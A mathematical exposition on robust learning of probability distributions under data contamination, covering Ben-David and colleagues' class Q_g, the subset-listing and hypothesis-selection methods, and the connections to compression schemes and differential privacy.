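With g(t) = t², the member with i = 13 and j = 10 produces (0, 0) with probability 0.9. If A₁₃ is {0, 2, 3}, it produces (0, 21), (2, 21) and (3, 21) with probability 0.03 each, and the identifying point (13, 22) with probability 0.01.

The members that share a value of j form a tier. Within a tier, the uniform part makes learning hard because A_i can be any finite set. The identifying point makes learning easy again because no other member can produce it and its coordinates give both i and j. Any other draw except (0, 0) reveals j but not i.

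Because of the common point, a learner can do well even on tiers whose identifying points are too rare to find. A member of tier j is at distance exactly 1/j from the distribution that always produces (0, 0). In tier 1,000, a learner that misses the identifying point can therefore output that distribution and be within 0.001 of the truth.

In each tier, the adversary removes a 1/g(j) fraction of the data to hide which member produced it, and this makes about 1/j of the probability impossible to learn. The unlearnable fraction is therefore about g(j)/j times the removed fraction. For a single tier, a large enough α is enough to cover this ratio. Across infinitely many tiers the ratio has no upper bound, so no single α works for all of them.

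### Learning the class from clean data

If the sample contains an identifying point (i, 2j+2), the learner outputs q_{i,j}. Otherwise it outputs the distribution that always produces (0, 0). A clean sample never contains two different identifying points, so the rule is unambiguous. The error is 0 if the sample contains the point and 1/j if it does not.

Let ε be the target accuracy and δ the acceptable failure probability.

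- If j ≥ 1/ε, the error is at most 1/j ≤ ε whether or not the learner finds the point. It cannot fail, even with no data.
- If j < 1/ε, the learner needs the identifying point. Since g is increasing, the point has probability 1/g(j) ≥ 1/g(1/ε). All n draws miss it with probability at most (1 − 1/g(1/ε))ⁿ, which is less than e^(−n/g(1/ε)). This is at most δ once n ≥ g(1/ε) · ln(1/δ).

So g(1/ε) · ln(1/δ) clean draws, with 1/ε rounded up to a whole number, are enough for every member of Q_g. The size of A_i does not appear in the bound because the learner never uses the uniform part.

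For g(t) = t², ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 × ln 20, or about 300 draws. Here is what happens in some of the tiers with 300 draws.

| Tier j | Probability of the identifying point | Chance that 300 draws miss it | Error after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0005% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.0123 | 2.4% | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4.9% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 97% | 0.01 |

Misses become common from tier 10 upwards, but at this accuracy they matter only below tier 10, where they are rare. Tier 9 is the worst case, and 242 draws would already be enough for it.

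A slower g makes the class cheaper to learn. With g(t) = t(1 + ln t), the same accuracy and confidence take 99 draws.

### Removing the identifying point

Now let an adversary remove the identifying point from q_{i,j}. The contamination level is η = 1/g(j). After rescaling, the source q′_{i,j} produces a uniformly random pair (a, 2j+1), with a in A_i, with probability

w = (1/j − 1/g(j)) / (1 − 1/g(j))

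and (0, 0) otherwise. Mixing the identifying point back in at weight η restores q_{i,j}, so this is subtractive contamination exactly as the definition has it. For g(t) = t², the formula simplifies to w = 1/(j + 1).

For every n, the contaminated sources of tier j include a copy of the family P(w, 4n) from the previous section. Lechner and Ben-David showed that guaranteeing error w/8 on this family takes at least n draws, so no sample size is enough for all the contaminated sources of tier j.

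A robust learner with constant α would have to reach error αη + ε for every ε > 0. Choose ε = 1/g(j), which makes the allowed error (α + 1)/g(j). The learner fails if this is at most w/8. Because w is at least 1/j − 1/g(j), it is enough to have

8(α + 1)/g(j) ≤ 1/j − 1/g(j), which is the same as g(j) ≥ (8α + 9) · j.

For every α, a function g that grows faster than linearly satisfies this condition for all large enough j. Therefore Q_g is not robustly learnable for any α, even against an oblivious adversary who only removes mass.

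When g(t) = t², α = 3 and j = 100, the identifying point has probability 0.0001, so the adversary removes 0.01% of the mass. The remaining uniform part has weight 1/101, or 0.0099, and no learner can guarantee error below 0.0099/8, or about 0.0012. Robust learning would require error of at most 3 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0004, about a third of that. For α = 30, the adversary uses tier 1,000, where removing one part in a million leaves an unavoidable error of 0.000125, while the bound allows only 0.000031.

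In tier 100, about 30,000 clean draws identify the member exactly with 95% probability. The removal deletes three of these draws on average. If A_i has 10¹⁷ elements, even a billion draws from the contaminated source would not make up for them, because the learner would see only about one ten-billionth of the set. In yes/no classification, each example an adversary deletes adds at most one mistake on the original sample. Here, deleting about three draws in 30,000 removes the information that identifies which of infinitely many distributions produced the rest.

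Ben-David and colleagues' printed proof contains some slips, none of which affects the theorem. The last bound for the clean-data learner swaps the conditions on j. The definition of weak learnability requires success with probability below δ, when it should require failure with probability below δ. The final requirement on g is printed as 8(α + 2)/j < g(j) but should be 8(α + 2)j < g(j), which is slightly stricter than the condition above.

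### How much the removal really costs

The factor 1/8 comes from the method of proof, and the true loss is larger. The random-set argument that gave an average error of almost 0.99 for uniform distributions also applies to the uniform part here. With large enough sets in a large enough range, the average error gets as close to w as we like.

A learner that ignores its data and always answers "always (0, 0)" has error exactly w. Once the identifying point is gone, no learner can guarantee a smaller expected error. In tier 100 the unavoidable error is about 0.0099, 99 times the share the adversary removed.

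With g(t) = t², an adversary who removes η = 1/j² thus forces an error of 1/(j + 1), or roughly √η. This class is a real instance of the first section's hypothetical example, in which a class is not robustly learnable because its error is √η.

The clean-data learner is also close to the best possible. If η is less than half of 1/j², at least half of the identifying point's probability remains, and the learner needs only about twice as many draws to find it. If η is larger, 1/j is at most √(2η), so missing the point adds little error. Removal cannot create false identifying points, so the learner's error is at most √(2η) + η + ε in every tier. At η = 0.0001 this bound is about 0.014 plus ε, while an error of 0.0099 is unavoidable.

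The error therefore still goes to zero as η does, and this holds for every class that is learnable from clean data. A draw from a source within η of the clean member can be coupled with a clean draw so that the two differ with probability at most η. Suppose a learner reaches accuracy ε with failure probability ¼ from n clean draws, and η is at most 1/(4n). Then a batch of n contaminated draws matches a clean batch with probability at least ¾, so the learner succeeds on a contaminated batch with probability at least ½. Running it on several batches and applying hypothesis selection to the outputs gives an error of about 3(ε + η) with high probability.

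An adversary at level η can thus reduce the learner's accuracy, at worst, to roughly what 1/η clean draws would give. In Q_g the adversary can do this much damage, so classes that need more clean data are also more fragile. With g(t) = 2ᵗ, reaching accuracy 0.05 takes about 3.1 million clean draws, and removing one part in a million of the probability mass is enough to hide the members of tier 20 and leave an error of 0.05.

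At the other extreme, g(t) = t(1 + ln t) gives a class that is easy to learn and hard to damage. The ratio of unavoidable error to removed mass in tier j is about ln j. This ratio grows without bound, but it reaches 20 only near tier 500 million, where the adversary removes about one part in ten billion. Under the theorem, this class and the class with g(t) = 2ᵗ are equally non-robust, though only the latter would be a concern in practice.

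If g were linear, say g(j) = cj, the separation would disappear. When η is less than half of 1/(cj), the identifying point keeps enough probability for the learner to find it. Otherwise 1/j is at most 2cη, and the answer "always (0, 0)" has error at most (2c + 1)η. The clean-data learner would then be robust to removal with α = 2c + 1. This is why the theorem requires g to grow faster than linearly, and why the clean sample size can be close to linear in 1/ε but not linear.

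### When the learner knows the contamination level

A robust learner has to work for every η without being told which one applies, but a learner for Q_g would fail in the same way even if it knew both η and j. The sources in the proof all come from the same tier, and the adversary removes the same share from each of them.

More generally, knowing η lowers the achievable α by at most a factor of 3, which Ben-David and colleagues show by adapting an earlier argument. Suppose that for every η, some learner that knows η reaches error αη + ε. A learner that doesn't know η can divide the range from 0 to 1 into steps of ε/(8α), run the learner for each level on a separate part of the sample, and use hypothesis selection to choose among the outputs. One of the levels is close to the true η, so the result has error at most 3αη + ε. For α = 3 and ε = 0.1, this takes 241 learners.

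The proof above exhibits, for each α, one level of η at which learning fails. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a version in which learning fails at every level in a range. For every α ≥ 1, there is a class that is learnable from clean data such that, for every η with 0 < η ≤ 1/(16α), no learner that knows η can guarantee error αη + ε for all ε. (Their statement includes η = 0, where the data are clean and the claim cannot hold.)

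The class is Q_g with g(t) = 32αt², so it depends on α. The adversary removes the identifying point and some of the common point, in the proportion 1 to j − 1, which together make up a share j/g(j) = 1/(32αj) of the mass. The remaining source has weight exactly 1 − 1/j on (0, 0) and 1/j on the uniform part.

Given η, let j be the largest whole number that is at most 1/(16αη). Then η lies between 1/(32αj) and 1/(16αj), because j + 1 is at most 2j, so the adversary has enough budget to make the removal. It removes any excess evenly from everything that is left, which changes nothing after rescaling. No learner can guarantee error 1/(8j), so none can guarantee αη + ε with ε = 1/(16j), which is at most 1/(16j) + 1/(16j) = 1/(8j).

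Let α = 3, so that g(t) = 96t², and let η = 0.01. Then j = 2, and each member of tier 2 has probability ½ on the common point, 0.4974 on the uniform part and 0.0026 on the identifying point. After a removal of 1%, the robust bound allows an error of about 0.061, but the proof shows that even 0.0625 cannot be achieved. The random-set argument gives a much larger unavoidable error, close to ½. Learning this class from clean data takes about 28,800 draws for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, compared with 300 for g(t) = t².

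The two theorems differ in the order of their quantifiers:

| | Order of the choices | Where learning fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown η | One class, then every α | At some η that depends on α |
| Known η | Every α, then a class for it | At every η from just above 0 to 1/(16α) |

In the 2023 conference version, Ben-David and colleagues called the two statements incomparable. Their theorem with a single class then covered only general contamination, in which the adversary moves the identifying point's mass onto the uniform part. The later version extends the theorem to pure removal, using the rescaling above.

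One class is enough for every α, even when the learner knows η, but over a narrower range of contamination levels. Take g(t) = t² and any α ≥ 1. For every η up to 1/(100α²), let j be 1/√η rounded up. The adversary's budget then allows it to remove the identifying point, and the error that the learner cannot achieve, 1/(8(j + 1)), is larger than αη. Choosing a different class for each α therefore only widens the range. For α = 3, it raises the upper end from about 0.11% to 2.1%.

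### Removal as censoring

The link between removal and selective censoring can be made exact. A source p′ comes from p by removal at level η if p′(x) ≤ p(x)/(1 − η) for every outcome x. The censor then keeps a draw of value x with probability

a(x) = (1 − η) · p′(x)/p(x)

and the draws that it keeps have distribution p′. Overall it keeps a share 1 − η. (Vallinayagam and colleagues write 1 + ε in place of 1/(1 − η), so their contamination level is η/(1 − η) in the notation used here. At small levels the two are nearly equal.)

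For Q_g, the censor removes every draw of the identifying point, so a(x) is 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else. It does not need to know which member produced the data, because dropping every pair whose second number is even and positive works for the whole class. An import script that rejects records with an unfamiliar type of serial number could do this without hostile intent. In tier 100 with g(t) = t², it would reject one record in 10,000.

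A censor leaves a sample of random size. It keeps about 999,900 of a million draws in tier 100. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that, for telling two distributions apart, fixing the number of draws before censoring rather than after makes at most a constant-factor difference. A log of how many records the censor dropped would not help a learner for Q_g, because the learner is missing i. The share of dropped records reveals g(j) and therefore j, but every surviving draw from the uniform part already reveals j.

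The same removal has almost no effect when there are only two candidates. Suppose the source is one of two known members of tier 100 whose sets have no element in common. Any draw other than (0, 0) then identifies the source. In clean data such draws have probability 1/100, and 299 draws include at least one with probability 95%. After the censor removes the identifying points, the probability is 1/101, and 302 draws are enough. The formula that Vallinayagam and colleagues derive for the hardest pair of censored sources implies that no other way of removing 0.01% would leave less evidence.

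Lechner and colleagues, who reuse Q_g for a later result, call the learning problem "somewhat contrived". The unlimited size of the sets is part of what makes it contrived, but the effect is large even when the sets are bounded. If every A_i contains only numbers from 1 to a billion, each tier has finitely many members, and hypothesis selection makes the class robustly learnable with α = 3. In tier 100, about 30,000 clean draws still identify the member exactly. After a removal of 0.01%, the bound of Lechner and Ben-David implies that reaching error 0.0012 takes at least 250 million draws.

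## 2023: why data added in advance cannot destroy learnability

An adversary who can only add data interferes far less with learning Q_g. If the added data makes up a share η of the mixture, the probability of drawing the identifying point falls from 1/g(j) to (1 − η)/g(j), so at η = 0.1 a learner needs about 11% more draws to find it. The adversary can also add false identifying points, but the learner can use fresh data to detect them.

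Ben-David and colleagues proved that every class learnable from clean data, not only Q_g, stays learnable when an oblivious adversary mixes in foreign data. If p is the clean member and the source is p′ = (1 − η)p + ηr, a single learner gets within 2η + ε of p for every η, without knowing η. Since p and p′ are at most η apart, its output is also within 3η + ε of p′. So α = 2 is enough for recovering the clean distribution and α = 3 for the contaminated one.

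### Listing every subset

The proof builds the robust learner out of any clean-data learner A, without using anything about how A works.

1. Draw a sample from the contaminated source and split it at random into two parts.
2. Run A on every subset of the first part and collect the outputs in a list.
3. Use the second part to choose one distribution from the list.

Suppose the first part has 20 points and η = 0.1. On average, 18 of them come from p and 2 from r. The learner can't tell which are which, but 20 points have only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and one of these contains exactly the clean points. These clean points are independent draws from p, because the adversary fixed r in advance and chance decides which draws come from r. If there are enough of them, A's output on that subset, q*, is very likely close to p.

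The first part must be large enough to contain a full clean sample for A. If η is at least ½, the bound 2η + ε is at least 1 and holds for any output, so only η below ½ matters. In that case, more than half of the first part is clean with high probability. Ben-David and colleagues therefore make the first part at least twice as large as the sample that A needs.

### Choosing from the list

The list contains a good distribution, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. Since a sample of bounded size may not be enough to measure each candidate's distance from the source, hypothesis selection looks only at events on which the candidates disagree. For two candidates q_i and q_j, let

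A_ij = {x : q_i(x) ≥ q_j(x)}

be the set of outcomes to which q_i gives at least as much probability as q_j. The statistician Yannis Yatracos based a selection method on these sets in 1985, and they are now called Yatracos sets or Scheffé sets. No other event separates the two candidates better, so the probabilities that q_i and q_j give to A_ij differ by exactly TV(q_i, q_j).

To score a candidate, the learner takes each Yatracos set and compares the probability the candidate assigns to it with the fraction of points in the second part that fall in it. The candidate's score is the largest difference, and the learner outputs the candidate with the lowest score.

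With 1,048,576 candidates there are about 10¹² Yatracos sets, but the number of draws needed to estimate all their probabilities grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 157,000 draws are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.01 with probability 95%. This requires the sets to be fixed independently of the second part of the sample. An adversary who sees the whole sample before adding data can break this independence.

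This is a slightly shortened derivation of the bound. Suppose q* is within τ of p and every estimated probability is within τ of its true value under p′.

1. For any set B, the probabilities p′(B) and p(B) differ by η · |r(B) − p(B)|, which is at most η. The observed share of every Yatracos set is therefore within η + τ of its probability under p, and within η + 2τ of its probability under q*. So the score of q* is at most η + 2τ.
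2. The learner's output q̂ has the lowest score, so its score is at most η + 2τ too.
3. Both q̂ and q* are on the list, so one of the Yatracos sets attains the distance between them. The probabilities that they give to this set are each within η + 2τ of the same observed share. Hence TV(q̂, q*) ≤ 2η + 4τ.
4. Since q* is within τ of p, TV(q̂, p) ≤ 2η + 5τ.

Setting τ = ε/5 gives 2η + ε. The factor is 2 because foreign data can both raise the score of q* by η and hide a discrepancy of η in a false candidate.

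The method needs a finite number of draws but an impractical amount of computation. For Q_g with g(t) = t², ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 300 clean draws are enough for the clean-data learner. The sample sizes in Ben-David and colleagues' proof come to about 90,800 draws for the first part and 2.9 billion for the second. The number of subsets of the first part has more than 27,000 digits. *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues, 2025) gives a selection algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of candidates, but this does not help much because any algorithm must look at each candidate at least once. Ben-David and colleagues set efficiency aside because they did not expect a method that works for every learnable class to be fast.

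### A false identifying point in Q_g

For some classes, such as Q_g, the list is short. The clean-data learner for Q_g looks only for an identifying point, so its output on a subset depends only on which identifying points the subset contains. (A subset may now contain two different identifying points, which never happens with clean data, and the learner can then use either.) The list therefore has one member for each identifying point in the first part, plus the distribution that always produces (0, 0).

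Suppose g(t) = t² and the true member has i = 13 and j = 5, so its set is {0, 2, 3}. It produces (0, 0) with probability 0.8, the pairs (0, 11), (2, 11) and (3, 11) with probability 0.0533 each, and the identifying point (13, 12) with probability 0.04. The adversary mixes in the point (20, 12) with weight 0.05, which identifies the member of the same tier with the set {2, 4}. In the contaminated data, the false point has probability 0.05 and the true one 0.038, so a learner that picks the member identified by the more frequent point gets the wrong one.

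If the first part has 80 draws, it contains the true point with probability 95%. If it also contains the false point, there are three candidates. They have four Yatracos sets when a set and its complement count as one.

| Set of outcomes | Contaminated source | True member | False member | Always (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1 |
| (0, 11), (3, 11), (13, 12) | 0.139 | 0.147 | 0 | 0 |
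| (2, 11), (4, 11), (20, 12) | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.200 | 0 |
| (0, 11), (2, 11), (3, 11), (13, 12) | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Largest difference from the source | | 0.047 | 0.139 | 0.240 |

The true member wins because, with 1,300 fresh draws, all four observed shares are within 0.045 of their true values with probability above 95%, which is accurate enough to preserve the ranking. The false member gives probability to (4, 11), which never occurs, and none to (0, 11) and (3, 11), which occur regularly. To hide this mismatch, the adversary would have to imitate the whole false member, not just its identifying point, which it cannot do with only 5% foreign data.

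The learner can still pick a false member if it is close to the true one. Suppose the true set has 1,000 numbers and the false one differs from it in a single number. If the false member's identifying point makes up 5% of the data, the true member's score is 0.05 and the false member's is 0.04, so the learner picks the false one. But the two members are 0.0402 apart, well within the allowed error of 2η = 0.1.

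### Why the same method cannot undo a removal

The contaminated sample still contains the whole clean sample after an addition, but only part of it after a removal. To use the same method in that case, the learner would have to guess the missing points and run A on every possible completion.

In tier 100 of Q_g, the missing point has the form (i, 202), where i can be any positive whole number. Across the completions, A outputs every member of the tier, so the list is infinite, and no finite sample is enough to estimate the probabilities of all its Yatracos sets at once.

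Limiting the sets to numbers from 1 to a billion makes the list finite again, but the logarithm of its length is about 700 million. Hypothesis selection then needs a number of draws proportional to that logarithm divided by ε².

The reduction by Hopkins and colleagues for yes/no functions also relies on a finite list, with labellings in place of subsets. Together, the two proofs suggest that a clean-data learner can be made robust when the contaminated sample leaves only finitely many possibilities for the clean one, and their number has a bound that depends only on the sample size. This is an inference, not a theorem from either paper.

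| Corruption | Possible clean versions of n points |
|---|---|
| Yes/no labels changed | At most 2ⁿ labellings |
| Points added | At most 2ⁿ subsets |
| Points removed, infinitely many possible outcomes | Infinitely many completions |
| Real-valued labels changed | Infinitely many labellings |

The separations in this subject occur in the last two rows, for Q_g and for the regression class whose labels encode the function in their fine digits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since yes/no classes of finite VC dimension remain learnable when examples are removed, even though the missing inputs could be anything.

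### Removal is the only obstacle

An adversary who may change the distribution in any way, up to distance η, can remove and add data at the same time. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if a class withstands removal with constant α, it also withstands arbitrary changes with constant 2α + 4. Robustness to removal and robustness to arbitrary changes are therefore equivalent, up to the constant.

Let q be the clean member and p the source, at distance η. The two share a common part of mass 1 − η. Rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1, the common part is a distribution c, and there are distributions r and s with

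p = (1 − η)c + ηr and q = (1 − η)c + ηs.

So the adversary has turned q into c by removing ηs, and then c into p by adding ηr. The class has a learner that is robust to the removal, and the subset method handles the addition. The proof runs the removal-robust learner, in place of A, on every subset of the first part. One subset consists only of draws from c. On that subset, up to a small error that shrinks with the sample size, the learner's output q* is within αη of c and therefore within (α + 1)η of p.

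The last step is to select a candidate from the list. When the source p is arbitrary, the score method above can choose a q̂ that is twice as far from q* as q* is from p. The error can then be three times the distance from q* to p, which gives a bound of 3(α + 1)η + ε. The printed proof of the constant 2α + 4 doesn't quite establish it, because its last line still contains the distance from q* to p, which may itself be (α + 1)η. A better selection method from Bousquet and colleagues reduces the factor from 3 to 2. The bound becomes 2(α + 1)η + ε, which is slightly better than the theorem requires. For α = 3, the constant is 12 with the score method, 10 in the theorem and 8 with the better method.

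The improved method can choose a distribution outside the list. It looks for any distribution q̂ that is at most ε farther from each candidate than the source is. At least one exists, because the source itself qualifies. If q* is the candidate closest to the source, at distance opt, then q̂ is within opt + ε of q*, so it is within 2 · opt + ε of the source.

The learner can't measure the source's distances to the candidates, but it can find lower bounds on them, starting from 0 for every candidate. As long as no distribution is within ε of meeting all the bounds at once, the minimax theorem yields one test function for each candidate, and the averages of these functions under the source show that at least one bound is too low. The learner estimates these averages from the data and raises that bound by ε/2. No distance exceeds 1, so with N candidates the process ends after at most 2N/ε steps.

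Combining this method with the list of subsets also improves the constants for additive contamination. The source p′ is within η of p, so its distance to the good candidate q* is at most η plus a small error. The output is within about η of q*, and therefore within η + ε of the clean p, whereas the score method guarantees 2η + ε. In the bound on the output's distance to the contaminated source p′, the constant multiplying η falls from 3 to 2.

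### How small the constants can be

Bousquet and colleagues used only two candidates to prove the lower bound of 3 for learners that must pick from the list when the source is arbitrary. They credited the lower bound of 2, for learners that may output anything, to 2014 work by Chan and colleagues, whose example also uses only two candidates.

Aamand and colleagues found and corrected an error in the original proof of the lower bound of 3. Their construction for two candidates, H₁ and H₂, also shows why it helps to output a distribution that is not on the list. They divide a huge finite set of outcomes into four equal regions, and each region into blocks of 101 outcomes. H₁ is uniform, except that it raises the probability of each outcome in region 1 to 1% above average and lowers that of each outcome in region 2 to 1% below average. H₂ does the same in regions 3 and 4.

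The source is a disguised version of H₁ or H₂. Disguising H₁ means giving probability zero to one random outcome in every block of region 1, and twice the average probability to one random outcome in every block of region 2. The total probability of a block is then 100 × 1.01 = 101 times the average in region 1, and 100 × 0.99 + 2 = 101 times the average in region 2. Every block therefore has the same probability as under the uniform distribution. As long as no two draws fall in the same block, the sample looks exactly like one from the uniform distribution, whichever candidate was disguised. With enough blocks, a fixed number of draws will almost never land in the same block twice.

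A learner that must choose between H₁ and H₂ can only guess. The distances from a disguised H₁ to H₁, the uniform distribution and H₂ are in the ratio 1.01 : 2 : 3.01. A wrong guess therefore has 2.98 times the smallest possible error, and longer blocks bring this factor arbitrarily close to 3. A learner that may output anything can output the uniform distribution, which has only 1.98 times the smallest possible error, whichever candidate was disguised.

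In the 2019 version, the random outcomes could fall anywhere in their region instead of one in each block. Aamand and colleagues pointed out that samples without repeated outcomes then no longer look uniform. In the extreme case, such a sample contains every outcome that the source can produce, so it has fewer draws from the region with the missing outcomes than from any other region. A uniform source could miss outcomes in any region. Bousquet and colleagues have since corrected their manuscript. Aamand and colleagues also showed that the best possible expected factor for a learner that outputs a mixture of N candidates is 3 − 2/N. When N is large, a mixture is therefore hardly better than a single candidate.

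These lower bounds don't apply directly to additive contamination, because the disguise also removes probability. Ben-David and colleagues knew of no lower bounds for the additive case, but a simple argument gives one for recovering the clean member. If two members are at distance η/(1 − η), the adversary can add foreign data to each so that the two contaminated sources are identical. Any output is then at least half that distance from one of the members. At η = 0.1, no learner can guarantee an error below 0.056, while an error of 0.1 + ε can be guaranteed. The best constant multiplying η that holds for every class therefore lies between ½ and 1.

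## 2023 to 2026: which extra properties guarantee robustness (compression, privacy, finite covers)

A learnable class can still be learned when foreign data is mixed in beforehand, but not necessarily when data is removed. Ben-David and colleagues asked whether either of two stronger properties, compression or privacy, would also protect against removal. Compression means that a few well-chosen draws determine each member of the class, and privacy means that some learner for the class keeps individual records private. Compression is not enough. Privacy is enough only in its strictest form, because that form forces the class to have a finite cover.

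### Rebuilding the source from a few draws

In a compression scheme, an encoder is given the source q and a sample from it, while a decoder is given only the class and the encoder's message. The encoder sends a few of the draws, possibly with a few extra bits, and the decoder turns this message into a distribution by a rule fixed in advance. A class has a compression scheme if, for every accuracy ε, the same limits on the sample size, the number of draws sent and the number of bits are enough for every q in the class. Within these limits, with probability at least ⅔ over the sample, there must be some message that the decoder turns into a distribution within ε of q.

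Ashtiani, Ben-David and colleagues introduced this definition in *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussians Mixtures* (2017) and proved that every class with such a scheme is learnable. A learner has no access to q, so it can't compute the encoder's message, but it can decode every possible message. Each message consists of t bits and τ of the learner's n draws, so there are at most n^τ · 2^t candidate distributions. Hypothesis selection then uses fresh data to pick a good one.

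The class Q_g compresses to a single point. The encoder sends the identifying point if the sample contains it and (0, 0) otherwise, and the decoder applies the rule of the clean-data learner to that one point. With g(t) = t² and ε = 0.1, a sample of 110 draws is enough. (Ben-David and colleagues print the sample size as 10/g(ε), but the argument needs 10 · g(1/ε).)

In a robust compression scheme, the source may be any distribution, and the decoder must output a distribution within α · opt + ε of it. A learner can try every possible message, so any class with such a scheme is robustly learnable. Q_g is not robustly learnable, so it has no robust compression scheme for any α.

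The encoder knows the source, but it can't name the true member because its message is limited in length. Suppose the source is uniform over an unknown set of a million numbers, and the encoder sees 100 draws from it. A message of five draws and 20 bits can take about 10¹⁶ values, far fewer than the number of sets that contain the 100 draws, so almost all of these sets have no message of their own.

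For yes/no classes, a compression scheme for clean samples always yields one for corrupt samples. The encoder finds the largest part of the sample that some function in the class fits and compresses that part. The same method handles additions to a distribution, because the clean draws are still in the sample for the encoder to choose from. It can't handle removal, because the removed points aren't in the sample.

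### Approximate privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a single record can influence what a randomized learner publishes. Let S and S′ be two samples that differ in one entry. A learner A is private with parameters κ and λ if, for all such pairs and every set B of outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ B] ≤ e^κ · P[A(S′) ∈ B] + λ.

κ and λ are the ε and δ of the privacy literature. Privacy is pure if λ = 0 and approximate if λ > 0. With κ = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁶, changing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most 2.72 times its original value plus one in a million.

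This definition resembles robustness, but it limits the effect of changing one record, whereas an adversary corrupts a fixed share of them. If 100 records out of 10,000 change, the definition allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is effectively no constraint. Any link between privacy and robustness therefore has to be indirect.

Ben-David and colleagues showed that Q_g has an approximately private learner, built on a tool called a stable histogram. For κ = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁶, it could work like this:

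1. Count how often each identifying point occurs in the sample, and ignore points that don't occur.
2. Add random noise to each count. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential curve, here with scale 2.
3. If some noisy count exceeds 28.6, output the member that the point with the highest noisy count identifies. Otherwise output "always (0, 0)".

Replacing one record changes at most two counts by one each, and noise of scale 2 ensures that this changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e. The remaining risk is that one person's record introduces a new identifying point. Such a point has a count of 1 and passes the threshold with probability one in two million, which is within the allowance λ.

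With g(t) = t² and ε = 0.1, tier 9 is again the hardest. In 4,000 draws its identifying point occurs about 49 times, so its noisy count exceeds the threshold more than 99% of the time. The learner without privacy needed about 300 draws. Privacy therefore requires about 13 times as much data here, and the class is as vulnerable to removal as before.

### A class that seems to need its private records

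Q_g is easy to learn privately, and Ashtiani conjectured in July 2022 that every learnable class has an approximately private learner. Bun, Kamath and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *Not All Learnable Distribution Classes are Privately Learnable*, using a construction they call a trapdoor, which is similar in spirit to Q_g.

Each distribution in the class has d hidden probabilities p₁, …, p_d. With probability w, a draw is a string of d bits, in which bit j is 1 with probability p_j. Otherwise, the draw is a single number, which is j with probability p_j and −j with probability 1 − p_j for a random position j. A string gives information about all d probabilities, while a number gives information about only one. The class contains such distributions for every d.

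For a target accuracy ε, Bun and colleagues set w = ε/2. The strings then have so little weight that the learner can get their distribution completely wrong and still reach accuracy ε. It only needs the average error in the p_j to be small, and for every d it can achieve this by averaging on the order of 1/ε² strings. That takes on the order of 1/ε³ draws in total.

A stable histogram doesn't help here because almost every string is different. A private learner has to average the strings position by position and add noise, but one record affects all d averages, so the noise has to grow with d. Bun and colleagues proved that every approximately private learner needs at least on the order of √d/κ draws at a fixed accuracy. Since d has no limit, no finite number of draws is enough for every d.

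The class is learnable only in a weak sense, though. To reach an error well below w, the learner would also have to get the distribution of the strings right, which takes on the order of d draws even without privacy. This is consistent with the theorem announced in the title of Afzali and colleagues' 2026 paper, that all learnable distribution classes are privately learnable. Here "learnable" means learnable to every accuracy, and the privacy has to be approximate, since pure privacy fails even for simple classes. Since every learnable class is learnable with approximate privacy, that property can't be what separates the robust classes from the others.

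### Pure privacy forces a finite cover

A stable histogram publishes only points that appear in the sample. Pure privacy rules this out, because any output with positive probability on one sample must have positive probability on every sample of that size. A purely private learner must therefore spread its probability over everything it might need to output, which limits the number of well-separated members in any class it can learn.

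Bun, Kamath, Steinke and Wu made this precise in *Private Hypothesis Selection* (2019) with a packing argument. A packing is a set of members that all lie more than some distance r apart. Suppose a packing has N members, and a purely private learner with n draws has probability at least 0.9 of coming within r/2 of whichever member is the source. For each member p_k, let B_k be the set of outputs within r/2 of p_k. These sets do not overlap.

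1. Fix any sample S₀ of size n. Every other sample of that size differs from it in at most n entries. Changing these entries one at a time changes the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^(κn).
2. The learner's output lands in B_k with probability at least 0.9 when the data come from p_k. Given S₀, it therefore lands in B_k with probability at least 0.9 · e^(−κn).
3. This is true for all N sets, and their probabilities given S₀ add up to at most 1. Hence N ≤ (10/9) · e^(κn).

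Under approximate privacy, step 2 would subtract a term that grows with n and λ, so the lower bound could be zero and N could be infinite.

Ben-David and colleagues use this bound to build a robust learner. Suppose a class has a purely private learner that needs n draws for accuracy ε/12 and failure probability 0.1 at κ = 1. Every packing with r = ε/6 then has at most (10/9) · eⁿ members. Every member of the class must be within ε/6 of some member of a largest such packing, or we could add it and get a larger one. That packing is therefore a finite cover of the class.

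Now let the source be any distribution at all, at distance opt from the class. Some distribution in the cover is within opt + ε/6 of it. Hypothesis selection over the cover, with a margin of ε/2, gives an error of at most

3 · (opt + ε/6) + ε/2 = 3 · opt + ε.

So the class is robustly learnable with α = 3 against any change of the distribution, including removal. With the better selection method of Bousquet and colleagues, α = 2 is enough.

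If the private learner needs 1,000 draws, the cover may have 10⁴³⁴ members. That is too many to check one by one, but the number of draws needed to select a member depends on the cover's size only through its logarithm. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 1.6 million draws are enough.

The proof uses the private learner only to show that the cover exists, and the robust learner it builds need not be private. Replacing the selection step with a purely private one makes the learner both robust and purely private. The same replacement shows that any class with a finite cover at every accuracy has a purely private learner, so the two conditions are equivalent. Q_g satisfies neither, because tier 2 has infinitely many members whose sets are pairwise disjoint, and any two of these are at distance ½.

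Privacy no longer guarantees protection against removal when the learner also has some public data. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2023) proved in *Private Distribution Learning with Public Data* that a class has a compression scheme exactly when it can be learned from a bounded number of public draws together with private draws protected by pure privacy. The learner uses the public draws to decode every possible message, which gives a finite list of candidates, and privately selects one. Q_g compresses to one point, so it can be learned this way, but the identifying point comes from the public draws, and an adversary can remove it from them.

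### Point masses have no finite cover but are robust

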